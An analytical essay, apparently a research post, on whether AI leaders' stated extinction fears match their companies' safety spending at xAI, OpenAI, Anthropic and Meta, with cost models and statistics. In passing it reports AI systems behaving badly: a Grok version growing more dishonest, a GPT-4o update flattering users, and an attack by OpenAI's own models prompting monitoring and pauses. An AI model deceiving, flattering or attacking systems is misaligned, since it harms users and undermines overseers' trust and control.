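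The best share is much larger if the leader also counts other people's lives. At $10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, or 170,000 annual budgets of $20 billion. With d at 20 percent and a at 20, the best share rises from 18 to 67 percent. With a at 5, it exceeds the entire budget. It still does with a at 0.4, where a company that considered only its own losses would spend nothing. A leader who claims to care about humanity therefore can't use low tractability as a good excuse for spending little, though a leader who cares only about the company could.

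A result above 100 percent means that the company should stop building the technology or that somebody else should add money. Economists disagree about whether to stop. In one of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, with an immediate one-off risk of extinction, society should develop transformative AI only if that risk is below 0.28 percent. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) shows that the acceptable risk depends heavily on people's attitudes to risk. People with low risk aversion would accept a 33 percent chance of extinction in return for much faster growth, while more cautious people would accept 2 percent or less. But even cautious people might accept 25 percent if AI also halved death rates. Jones wonders in passing whether entrepreneurs are just not very risk averse.

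Musk's belief that abundance is the most likely outcome could justify building AI at his stated odds, but it would not justify leaving those odds at 20 percent if a moderate amount of money could lower them.

### Shares of a fast-growing budget

A safety team's share of a fast-growing budget can also mislead, because it can fall while the team's compute grows. Whether that is neglect depends on whether safety progress follows the amount spent or the share. Suppose it follows the amount, and the budget triples while the danger and the loss stay the same. Each percentage point of the budget then buys three times as much research, so a rises from 20 to 60. V falls from 10 to 3.3, because the same loss equals fewer annual budgets. The best share drops from 18 to 6 percent, which is the same sum of money as before.

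Gan makes the opposite assumption, that safety knowledge grows with the share of compute. A company then has to keep devoting 5 percent just to learn at the same rate, even though 5 percent is twice as much compute after six months in the model. This is plausible if larger models have new faults that researchers can study only with larger experiments. It is less plausible for theoretical work, where a good idea doesn't need more compute just because the company has more chips. The truth is probably between the two assumptions, so a falling share is a warning sign but doesn't prove neglect unless the amounts are also known.

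### What would justify xAI's staffing

xAI's three dedicated safety engineers were perhaps 1 percent of its technical staff in mid-2025. Treating that as its share of spending, the model can show what Musk would have had to believe for 1 percent to be the right choice. The table starts with d at 20 percent, a at 20 and V at 10, and changes one number at a time.

| Assumption | Starting value | Value at which 1% is the best share |
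|---|---|---|
| Starting risk | 20% | 0.6% |
| Cost of a catastrophe | 10 annual budgets | 0.3 annual budgets |
| Tractability, if safety work does almost nothing | 20 | 0.5 |
| Tractability, if safety work is extremely effective | 20 | About 730 |

A starting risk of 0.6 percent contradicts what Musk was saying at the time. It is compatible with his description of the risk as "not zero" in July 2026, but so is almost any other estimate. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that two months later he was among the industry leaders who said AI development needed to slow down. That is an odd position for someone who thinks the danger is negligible.

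Musk's remarks to Patel fit a low estimate of the loss from an AI catastrophe better than a high one, because they suggest that he may count some futures without human control as successes. But his 20 percent estimate was for "annihilation", and a company would struggle to justify to its shareholders valuing its own destruction at less than four months' spending.

Musk's remarks on tractability don't support either extreme. He called tracing deception inside a model a solvable problem, which is hard to reconcile with safety work being almost useless. He also said he saw no way to stop AI, but someone could believe that development can't be halted and still expect research to make the systems safer. The other extreme would require three people to cut the risk from 20 percent to about 0.01 percent, and Musk's unfinished remark to Patel about "several hundred people" suggests he didn't think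 three were enough.

When he told critics in February 2026 that everyone's job is safety, he was disputing the 1 percent figure without relying on any of these assumptions. If enough safety work was embedded in other jobs, the true share could have reached 5 percent, which a leader with a high estimate of tractability could defend.

OpenAI's leaders would have more trouble arguing that safety research is hopeless, given their 2023 pledge. If they decided after making it that the team deserved only 1 or 2 percent, they owed the public an explanation of what they had learned about the problem since then.

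## Why leaders who warn of extinction may spend little on safety

Musk and Altman may have kept their safety budgets small without working out what their stated fears implied. They may have warned of extinction because it was useful, or believed that their ordinary research already made AI safer. They may also have feared falling behind rivals, lacked the power to spend more, or doubted that spending would help. Several of these explanations can apply to the same person. For instance, a leader might warn of extinction partly to attract recruits, then neglect safety because a rival has released a better model.

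### Warnings as strategy

A leader who warns of extinction for strategic reasons can be expected to sound most alarmed when alarm attracts staff, money or helpful laws, and to spend only as much on safety as the audience can see. OpenAI's early history partly fits this. The New Yorker's investigation, which Mowshowitz quotes, describes programmers taking significant pay cuts to join OpenAI, which Altman told them would remain a pure nonprofit. OpenAI's founders had vowed not to put speed ahead of safety.

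Leike's remark that the compute pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool" suggests that this appeal still worked in 2023. It doesn't show that OpenAI made the pledge for that reason, since a sincere promise would also have persuaded safety researchers to stay. But OpenAI got most of the benefit when it made the promise, while keeping it would have meant setting aside chips every quarter for four years. That gave OpenAI a reason to promise a lot of compute and deliver little of it, even if nobody planned to.

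In 2017, according to the same New Yorker investigation, Altman also warned US intelligence officials of a Chinese "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions in public money to compete with it. When they asked for evidence, he said, "I've heard things." He promised one official he would follow up but never did. Altman says he doesn't recall putting it exactly that way. The warning was about a rival country, not extinction, but it suggests that he was willing to raise an alarm on thin evidence when money was at stake.

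Other critics think the companies want regulation that would hurt their competitors. *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) reports the venture capitalist Roger McNamee's view that OpenAI and Anthropic are in "panic mode" because Chinese companies offer similar models far more cheaply. McNamee thinks they hope the government will ban competing open-source models in the name of safety. He was guessing at their motives, and some of OpenAI's behaviour doesn't fit. In September 2026 Altman called off the company's plan to go public that year, citing safety. That would not help protect a share sale, unless he expected the sale to go badly. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has also quietly lobbied against bills that largely matched what Altman had asked for in public. A company seeking rules to shut out its rivals would presumably have supported them. The lobbying fits better with wanting to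 look responsible without accepting the burdens of regulation.

Musk's behaviour that month looks more improvised than strategic. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives", Musk called the affair a "psy op". Legum reports that he soon more or less agreed that AI had a one-in-ten chance of causing human extinction. That returned him to the low end of the range he used to give, two months after he had told The Economist only that the risk was "not zero".

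In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 percent or higher. He also notes that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. The survey makes it more likely that the danger is real, but leaders can exploit a real danger. The timing of the leaders' warnings is better evidence of sincerity. Altman published his first warning before OpenAI existed, although he was recruiting for it by the end of the same year.

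Warnings also create problems that a pure strategist would want to avoid. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes a campaign against people who warn about AI. Industry insiders and political groups have promoted the campaign, and it has influenced the White House. Musk used OpenAI's founding promises against it in his lawsuit. He then lost a fight to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026). Both companies were easier to embarrass because their leaders had claimed to be protecting humanity.

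### Musk's truth-seeking AI and OpenAI's gradual releases

Musk has a theory of AI safety that doesn't obviously require a large safety team. At xAI's launch in July 2023, he said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", Fortune (2023) reports. He argued that such a system would want to understand the universe and would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity". In a transcript on Readwise, he contrasts people with the solar system's planets, moons and asteroids. He also planned not to give the AI explicit moral rules, according to Dazed.

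This argument has serious gaps. Biologists find mice interesting and still experiment on them. A curious AI might keep only a few people, or none if it decided that its records of them were enough. The argument also assumes that developers can make a system care about the truth and not just about pleasing its raters. Doing that is a large part of the alignment problem, which Musk's plan was supposed to make easier. Still, an honest system would be safer than a dishonest one even if it had no special interest in people, because its overseers could find out what it was doing by asking it.

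If Musk acted on this theory, xAI would spend little on making Grok refuse requests and a lot on making it honest. The first part fits what a former employee told Field, that Musk was trying to make Grok "more unhinged because safety means censorship, in a sense, to him". At the OpenAI trial, the company's lawyer, William Savitt, suggested that Grok had learned from racist and sexist content. Musk answered that reading such things doesn't make you racist or sexist, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*.

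Musk's theory could justify thin content filters, but it also implies that honesty should have been xAI's largest safety project. xAI instead set Grok a lax limit on lying, and Grok 4.1 was more dishonest than Grok 4.

OpenAI has a different theory, which it calls iterative deployment. It releases increasingly capable models in stages so that it can learn how people use and misuse each one, and so that society has time to adapt. This approach has a good argument behind it, because developers have repeatedly failed to foresee what people would do with chatbots. It would also explain why OpenAI moved Superalignment's researchers closer to its current models in 2024 and now spends heavily on monitoring.

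Releasing models in stages is weakest against the danger OpenAI described in 2023, because a developer can't learn from a mistake that nobody survives. It also can't be the reason OpenAI broke with its plan to devote a new team and a fifth of its compute to superintelligence, since the company was already releasing models in stages when it announced that plan.

On either theory, work that makes a model more capable can also count as safety work. A leader could then call almost the whole research budget safety spending, and outsiders would have trouble disproving it. The leader's choices when capability and safety conflict are more informative. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra when it did badly on alignment tests, and xAI does not appear to have made a comparable choice.

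### Competition and money

Musk and Altman have both argued, in different ways, that a responsible developer has to keep up with its competitors. If somebody will build dangerous AI anyway, the world may be safer if the most careful company builds it first, and safety work that makes that company lose its lead could do more harm than good. Musk said in 2023 that he didn't want to be on the sidelines of the AI race, and Altman had persuaded him to help fund OpenAI partly by arguing that Google shouldn't be the company to build AI. But every developer can believe it is the careful one, and if they all act on that belief, they all spend less on safety and none of them gains a lead.

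People at OpenAI saw this coming. Page Hedley, its policy and ethics adviser, proposed a coalition of AI developers in 2017 to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley recalls that Brockman kept returning to the same questions: "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" (Alexander quotes the exchange from The New Yorker.)

OpenAI's charter committed it to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to building artificial general intelligence and help it instead. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, asked Altman to protect this clause in a deal with Microsoft. Altman agreed, but Amodei later found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. According to the account Mowshowitz quotes, Altman denied that the provision existed even after Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he doesn't remember this. If the account is right, OpenAI gave an investor power over one of its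 most important safety commitments years before the compute pledge.

Both men had to discuss money and safety under oath at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in spring 2026. Musk told his own lawyer that nobody who hoped to profit from AI should control it, or it could end up "killing us all", according to Axios. Savitt then asked whether operating for profit was a safety risk for an AI company. Musk said it "creates some safety risk", and answered "Yes" when Savitt asked whether xAI suffered from that risk (Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026)). He added that he didn't object to for-profit AI companies, only to turning a charity into one.

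Musk made this admission under oath and against his own interest, which makes it more useful than most of his public warnings. But it is vague, because "some" risk could be very little, and he didn't say that the pursuit of profit had reduced xAI's safety budget.

Altman testified that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop AI that was both safe and powerful (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*). OpenAI's lawyers said the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind (The Decoder, 2026). They also pointed to the nonprofit's stake in the business, then worth about $200 billion (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). This is a reasonable answer to the charge that OpenAI had no good reason to seek profit, but it doesn't explain how the company used the money. Altman's argument would be stronger if the share spent on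 safety had not fallen as OpenAI raised more.

OpenAI also argued that Musk had accepted a for-profit when he expected to control it. In 2017 the founders discussed giving him a majority interest in a for-profit subsidiary and the right to fill four of its 12 board seats, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would each have filled one. Musk said new investors would soon have diluted his majority. Savitt implied that Musk became more concerned about safety whenever someone else was in charge.

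Musk's donations partly support this. OpenAI announced in 2015 that he had committed to giving up to $1 billion over time, but he gave $38 million, less than 4 percent of that. He testified that he had begun to lose trust in the other founders around 2017, which is a fair reason to stop donating. But if distrust of other people's projects was the obstacle, he should have spent generously on safety at xAI, which he controlled.

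The court never decided whose account was right. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person advisory jury deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026), so OpenAI's victory does not vindicate its record on safety.

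If competition holds down safety spending, companies that are behind should spend the least. xAI was behind, and one former employee told Field that "everything is a catch-up." Kim alleges that Jimmy Ba, who ran research and safety, said he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed poorly (Bellan, 2026, *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety*).

xAI seems to have lacked time and interest more than money. In 2026 SpaceX bought Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, for $60 billion. A hundred safety researchers at $5 million each would cost $500 million a year, less than 1 percent of that price. SpaceX also sells computing capacity to Anthropic, which Platformer's *Did xAI just concede the AI race?* takes as a sign that Musk wasn't ahead. SpaceX could probably have set aside some of that capacity for alignment research.

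### Who had the power to spend more

Musk can't easily blame a lack of authority, since he controlled xAI. He may have delegated safety to the wrong person. According to Kim's complaint, Ba tried to avoid legally required European tests of a model called Grok Code 1 in August 2025 by misrepresenting aspects of it, and Musk "ultimately had to intervene". If this is true, Musk was willing to overrule Ba when he knew about a problem. A former employee told Field that xAI often decided what to release in a company-wide group chat that included Musk, which would have put him in a position to know about many problems.

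Inattention is therefore a better excuse for Musk than powerlessness. One exchange at the trial hinted at inattention. Savitt asked about OpenAI's "safety card", and Musk replied, "Why would it be a card?" Ars Technica treats this as an admission that he didn't recognise a kind of document his own company publishes. But the usual terms are "system card" and "model card", so he may just have been mocking Savitt's wording.

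Altman had less formal power, and the failed attempt to remove him in November 2023 shows how staff could react to a sudden change of leadership. Sutskever, a board member who also led Superalignment, had collected about seventy pages of Slack messages to show why Altman and Brockman shouldn't run OpenAI. The board dismissed Altman and pressed him on a call to admit to a pattern of deception. People on the call say he replied, "I can't change my personality." He then set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house in San Francisco.

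The board never clearly explained why it fired Altman, and some employees feared losing the chance to sell shares worth millions of dollars. When OpenAI seemed likely to collapse, Sutskever begged the other directors to reconsider, according to an extract on Slashdot. Altman returned within days. Two of the directors who had voted against him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

The revolt over Altman's firing doesn't show that staff and investors would have rebelled against a more cautious OpenAI. The board wasn't asking them to accept a bigger safety budget. Its complaint was mainly about Altman's honesty, although safety came into it. For example, McCauley learned from an employee about the early release of GPT-4 in India, which Altman had failed to mention during many hours of briefings. Employees might have been just as angry if a board had abruptly dismissed a popular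 chief executive over something unrelated to safety.

The crisis also left Altman stronger. If he had wanted to give the Superalignment team its chips that December, the employees who had just seen him return probably would not have stopped him. But the team reportedly never got them, and OpenAI dissolved it the following May.

Staff pressure could also have worked in favour of safety. OpenAI's executives once considered a plan to make countries compete to fund the company, but dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. Hedley thought Altman cared more about losing staff than about the possibility that the plan would cause a war. Investors probably limited Altman more than staff did, since Microsoft reportedly had a veto over mergers and other backers had pressed for the restructuring. But no public evidence suggests that Altman proposed a larger safety budget and investors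 refused it.

### Fatalism

A leader who thinks that no amount of safety work would help has little reason to pay for it, as the expected-cost calculation showed. Among leaders at the two companies, Ba comes closest to being an open fatalist. Kim alleges that Ba once told him, "AI will kill us all anyway." This is a single remark, Kim is suing over his dismissal, and Ba may have been joking. If he meant it, xAI had put someone in charge of safety who thought the work was pointless.

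Musk is fatalistic about controlling AI. In August 2026 he told Cursor's employees that AI would inevitably become impossible for people to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before other companies did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, objects that it can't matter who builds it first if nobody will be able to control it.

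Musk's reasoning makes more sense when combined with his theory about truth-seeking. If people are bound to lose control, the future may depend on the values an AI system has when that happens, and whoever builds it first may get to choose them. But this is a reason to spend more on alignment, because a company that expects to lose control of its AI has limited time to get the system's values right and can't count on correcting them later.

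Altman and Brockman don't seem to be fatalists. They have consistently described alignment as a problem that researchers can solve, and in November they proposed limits on AI that would make sense only if people could still keep control.

### How well each explanation fits

The table ranks the explanations for each company, with 1 as the best fit. The rankings are judgements, and the top two are close at both companies.

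| Explanation | xAI | OpenAI | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition and money | 1 | 1 | Safety budgets before and after a rival's major release |
| A different theory of safety | 2 | 3 | Resources for honesty research at xAI, and for dangers that gradual release can't reveal at OpenAI |
| Warnings as strategy | 4 | 2 | Internal messages about why OpenAI promised 20 percent |
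| Fatalism | 3 | 5 | Good safety projects that leaders rejected as pointless |
| Limited authority | 5 | 4 | Safety spending that a leader requested and a board or investors refused |

Competition ranks first among the explanations for xAI because a company rushing to catch up might neglect both content filters and honesty, whereas Musk's theory would justify neglecting only the filters. But OpenAI and Anthropic were also racing and had far more safety staff. Musk's dislike of restrictions probably explains part of that difference. Fatalism ranks third, mainly because of Ba, and would drop to fourth if Kim's allegation is false.

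Competition best explains why OpenAI's executives refused to give Superalignment more chips, and strategy helps explain why the company had promised so many. The pauses of 2026 also fit competition, though they fit fatalism very badly. Anthropic was holding back releases in August as well, so OpenAI had less to lose by slowing down.

Kim's lawsuit may produce the most useful evidence about xAI. If the case gets far enough for his lawyers to obtain internal messages, those messages could show whether Musk ordered safety testing and checked that anyone was doing it. For OpenAI, the quarterly compute budgets from 2023 and 2024 would reveal more than anything its leaders have said. If Superalignment's share began to rise and then fell when a competitor released a strong model, competition would be the more likely cause. If it never rose, and nobody had worked out what a fifth would cost before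 announcing it, the pledge was probably a recruiting and retention tool from the start.

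## What two counterexamples show about beliefs and safety budgets

xAI alone refutes the rule that any leader who fears extinction will spend some decent minimum on preventing it, provided that Musk meant what he said. In early 2025 he put the chance of annihilation at 20 percent. A few months later his company had four safety staff, at most 0.27 percent of its employees, and it is hard to imagine anyone defending a minimum that low. OpenAI set its own minimum in 2023, a fifth of the compute it had secured, and then reportedly gave its Superalignment team far less.

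If Musk was exaggerating the risk of extinction, xAI is not evidence of how sincere fear affects a safety budget. But outsiders can hear only the public warning, and at xAI the warning was a poor indicator of safety spending whether or not he believed it.

The stricter rule, that the more worried of two leaders always devotes the larger share to safety, is harder to refute. OpenAI can't serve as the company with the less worried leader, because Altman has never put a number on the risk of extinction. Meta is a better candidate, but it hasn't published the staffing figures needed to test the rule.

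### How many exceptions a tendency allows

The claim that more worried leaders tend to devote larger shares of their budgets to safety can be true despite several exceptions. Suppose worry and safety share follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation r. The chance that a company is above the median on one and below it on the other is then 1/2 − arcsin(r)/π. If r is 0.5, that chance is one third, so we would expect two such mismatches among six companies.

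Critics of xAI and OpenAI allege that both companies have a worried leader and a small safety budget. Mismatches of this kind make up half of all mismatches, so if the correlation (r) between worry and safety budget is 0.5, the expected number among six companies is one, and two would not be unusual.

| Correlation, r | Chance that a company is a mismatch | Mismatches expected among six | Chance that two or more of the six combine high worry with low spending |
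|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.0 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 2.0 | 26% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 1.2 | 12% |

Someone who initially thought correlations of 0 and 0.5 were equally likely should raise the probability of no correlation from 50 to about 64 percent after learning that at least two of the six were worried underspenders. This is a small shift, given how famous the two cases are.

The calculation assumes that the six companies are independent draws from a large hypothetical population, and that the medians are those of the population. The bell-curve assumption matters less than it might seem, because only the rankings count, and a few very large safety shares would not distort the result if they were put on a logarithmic scale. Independence is the weak assumption, because a shock such as a rival's release affects all the developers at once. The six companies therefore provide less information than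 six independent cases would.

Even six independent cases would be weak evidence about whether companies that worry more about extinction spend a larger share of their budgets on safety. If both were measured perfectly and the correlation was 0.5, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −0.5 to 0.9. An 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of that size would require about 29 companies, and the *AI Safety Index* graded only nine.

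OpenAI may not be a counterexample, which would leave xAI as the only clear one of the two. By Olson's count, as Mentat summarises it, OpenAI's safety share was slightly above the average of four leading developers, and the company came second in the summer index. OpenAI spent little compared with its promise, and perhaps compared with the danger, but a correlation depends only on how the company compares with other developers.

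The way these cases came to attention also biases the picture. With r at 0.5, the chance that at least one of nine companies combines high worry with low spending is 81 percent, so a reporter looking for hypocrisy will usually find an example. Calm leaders with large safety budgets should be just as common under the model, but nobody writes exposés about them. OpenAI is a famous case partly because it made a promise that outsiders could compare with reports from inside the company, which isn't possible for a developer that never made one.

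### Anthropic and Meta

Two companies that weren't chosen for their hypocrisy make a useful comparison with xAI and OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, once put the chance that AI goes "very, very badly" at 25 percent, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of reporting by The Information. That outcome is vaguer than Musk's "annihilation", so it isn't clear which man is more worried. This year a director suggested a publicity campaign about AI's benefits, such as drug discovery, and Amodei refused, saying that humanity's survival was at stake.

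| Company | Stated risk | Best evidence of safety share | Index score, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei: 25% chance of going very badly | 6% of research compute in one week of July 2026 | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Extinction possible, no number | About 200 staff, or 4%, in March 2026 | C (2.28) |
| Meta | LeCun dismissive while he was there | Named teams, no numbers | D+ (1.32) |
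| xAI | Musk: 20% chance of annihilation | Four staff in mid-2025, at most 0.27% | F (0.65) |

Anthropic's 6 percent for safety is a small share of a very large sum. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went to research and development, an assumption based on OpenAI's split in 2025, safety research was using compute worth about $1.2 billion a year. That is almost three times what Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2023. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that research and development led by AI took twice safety's share, about 12 percent, in the same week.

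There is little evidence on safety staffing at Anthropic. Subtracting OpenAI's and xAI's staff from Olson's total of 373 leaves about 170 safety staff for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together, fewer than OpenAI had alone. Anthropic may still have had a larger share of its staff working on safety than OpenAI did, since it was a smaller company. In its answer to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, Anthropic named teams for alignment science, interpretability, safeguards and testing for dangerous abilities, but gave no headcount. The evidence for its lead therefore comes mostly from the index and the judgement of people who follow the company closely. One of them, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls its safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

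Anthropic fits the tendency, but it doesn't show that Amodei's fears caused the spending. Jan Leike and John Schulman both moved there from OpenAI, and a company that attracts people like them will do a lot of safety research whoever runs it. Amodei's time at OpenAI provides better evidence for the causal claim. Before training began on GPT-3, the language model of 2020, his safety team worried that it might reach human-level intelligence, and 凤凰网 reports that this delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft for months. In that case, a worried executive with some authority did impose a delay, although GPT-3 did not reach human-level intelligence.

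Meta is usually cited as having the opposite attitude because Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until late 2025, publicly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity. But LeCun didn't set Meta's budget. Mark Zuckerberg controls the company's votes, as Musk does at xAI, and has said much less about extinction. In the 2026 survey, Meta named a team for preparedness, red teaming (attacking one's own model to find its flaws) and alignment, as well as an AI security team. Meta therefore probably has more safety staff than xAI's four, but it is a far larger company, so they could be a smaller share of its workforce.

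Between the winter and summer editions of the index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and overtook xAI. This may be because Meta published a more detailed safety framework, rather than because LeCun left. The Future of Life Institute notes that five developers, including xAI, published or updated frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Meta and xAI both still got an F for existential safety. If the index is a fair guide to effort, Meta, the less worried company, is now ahead, which would break the strict rule. But the index grades documents as well as effort, so the ranking doesn't prove that Meta is making more effort.

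### OpenAI's words and spending since 2023

Following one company over time avoids some of these problems, since OpenAI has had the same chief executive throughout, apart from a few days in November 2023. But its size, investors and staff have changed greatly, so this is still far from a controlled experiment.

| Period | Public warnings | Safety investment | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI could cause extinction | A fifth of compute promised, much less reportedly delivered | Altman's dismissal and return |
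| 2024 | Calmer | Superalignment dissolved, about half of the AGI safety staff gone | Pressure to restructure |
| 2025 | Calm until November | Some specialist hiring, no clear rise in the total | Restructuring completed |
| January to June 2026 | Concern about concentrated power | New governance framework | California's law and the EU code |
| July to November 2026 | Gravest since 2023 | Two pauses, a withheld model, expensive monitoring | Attack on Hugging Face |

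The 2023 extinction warning led to little safety investment. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls that in mid-2023 early results in training models to reason convinced him that he would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people. He and a colleague spent that night at the office, "wondering how to alert people to the significance of this". At least two senior researchers had therefore become much more confident that superhuman AI was coming in about the same months that OpenAI's Superalignment team began asking for chips. Pachocki became chief scientist in May 2024, the month OpenAI dissolved the team. He was recalling events from three years earlier and may not have controlled the compute budget, but the episode is hard to reconcile with the idea that belief alone increases safety funding.

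In 2026 the spending came before the graver language. OpenAI paused training in August, Pachocki published his essay on 6 September, and Altman and Brockman wrote about keeping control of the future on 30 November. Belief could still have been a cause, because the leaders could have become alarmed in July, acted, and written about it later. An incident may lead to safety spending partly by frightening people.

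OpenAI's safety purchases help separate the two motives. A leader newly frightened of superintelligence should spend more on dangers that haven't appeared yet, while one who wants to prevent a repeat of the last accident should spend on whatever failed. OpenAI's new money went mostly to containment and monitoring. But the spending wasn't purely a repair, since Astra's cyber test results, a warning rather than an accident, also contributed to the August pause.

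OpenAI followed the same pattern in smaller episodes. It withdrew a 2025 update to GPT-4o after the update made the model flatter users. As lawsuits over suicides multiplied, it added tests that simulate long conversations about self-harm and emotional reliance, and offered $2 million in grants for research on AI and mental health. These responses are sensible, but a company that adds safeguards only after problems appear will be too late to prevent a catastrophe that gives no warning.

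New laws seem to have changed documents more than budgets. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI (2026) said that some of its internal practices already exceeded legal requirements. In the survey that closed in early June, it said that outside safety tests of its latest model had finished only after many of its own teams were using the model. By November, after the attack, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* included alignment tests and close monitoring among its safeguards for internal use.

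Competition explains the generally low level of safety spending better than its timing. OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, by You's estimate, so competition was at its most intense when OpenAI paused. Anthropic told reporters in August that it saw no need to pause. OpenAI stopped some of its training anyway, and it won't bill customers for the extra monitoring, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). Of the three influences, incidents best match the pattern of OpenAI's spending, though the evidence is mainly one company's behaviour during one summer of incidents.

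The OpenAI Foundation's spending is harder to classify. The foundation has committed $25 billion to curing disease and to "AI resilience", and in March 2026 it promised to invest at least the first $1 billion within a year. It hasn't said how much of that is for AI, and none of it is part of OpenAI's own safety budget. If a large share reaches alignment researchers by March 2027, it would be the clearest case yet of OpenAI's wealth funding work on future dangers.

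### When belief might matter

A more careful hypothesis is that a leader's belief affects the safety budget only if the leader also thinks safety work lowers the risk and has the authority to redirect resources, and the company has money or chips it can spare without endangering itself.

At OpenAI in 2023, the people who believed in the safety work did not control the chips it needed. Leike and Sutskever thought the problem was urgent and solvable within four years, but Leike had to ask other executives for chips, which were scarce, and those executives reportedly considered the pledge unrealistic. If this hypothesis is right, the pledge was likely to fail even if everyone who announced it was sincere.

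Anthropic has more of the ingredients. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale, a company owned by the seven founders will hold 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake will elect most of the board. Whether Anthropic has money to spare is harder to judge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that the company has $131 billion on hand but has committed itself to roughly $800 billion of compute. He also concludes that Anthropic plays down existential risk in the filing and won't slow its development unless the rest of the industry does. Even with a worried leader, a sympathetic board and large cash reserves, Anthropic gives safety 6 percent of its research compute, far below the third that Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues called for.

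xAI is the hard case. Musk stated a high risk, called the tracing of deception inside models a solvable problem, controlled the company, and could have paid for a hundred safety researchers. If the three conditions were enough to turn belief into spending, xAI would have had a large team. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that Musk privately doubted one of them, or simply wasn't paying attention. Either may be true, but a hypothesis that survives every case by guessing at Musk's private thoughts predicts nothing. The conditions are better understood as necessary, not sufficient. They can explain why belief failed to move a budget, but they can't guarantee that it will.

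Several findings would refute this weaker version:

- a leader who thinks safety research is hopeless becomes more worried and raises its budget anyway
- a company with no chips to spare does the same
- a safety team's share grows because its own members became more alarmed, against the wishes of everyone who controls the budget.

OpenAI's pauses come close to the second of these, since the company was still losing money, but an attack by its own models was probably a bigger influence than any change in Altman's estimate. It would be more damaging to find that budgets don't change with belief even where all three conditions hold. A fair test would require scoring the conditions from documents before looking at the budgets, then following several developers for a few years.

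Doubt about whether safety work is effective may also be a weaker excuse than it seems. In Gan's model, committing a constant share of compute to safety before anyone knows how effective the research will be loses little, unless the safety work also advances capability. Leaders at both companies can point to work that improves safety and capability together, so this exception may matter a great deal in practice.

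### Figures to ask for, and what the law requires

Warnings and safety frameworks reveal little about spending, so a regulator, investor or job applicant should ask how much staff and compute a company devotes to safety and how long it delays releases for safety work.

The Future of Life Institute's survey question is a good model for asking about staff, and companies can answer it. xAI answered it in 2025. Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI, declined that year but reported a product safety team of more than ten people in 2026.

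Compute is harder to define. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss any capability research, which gives a cautious figure for safety. Auditing remains a problem. Dean and Larsen want developers to log every job's chip-hours, and think extra checks could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies try to cheat. If that means six percentage points of all compute, an auditor could be unable to tell whether a safety programme the size of Anthropic's existed. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor its figures, which should help. A quarterly total would also be more useful than a figure for one week in July.

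The delay figure should include the planned and actual release dates of each major model, the days of training lost to safety problems, and any models the company withheld. OpenAI has published only part of this.

Neither of the main sets of rules requires developers to publish any of this. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' role. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The Act also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. A developer can comply without disclosing how many people work on safety or how much compute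 they get.

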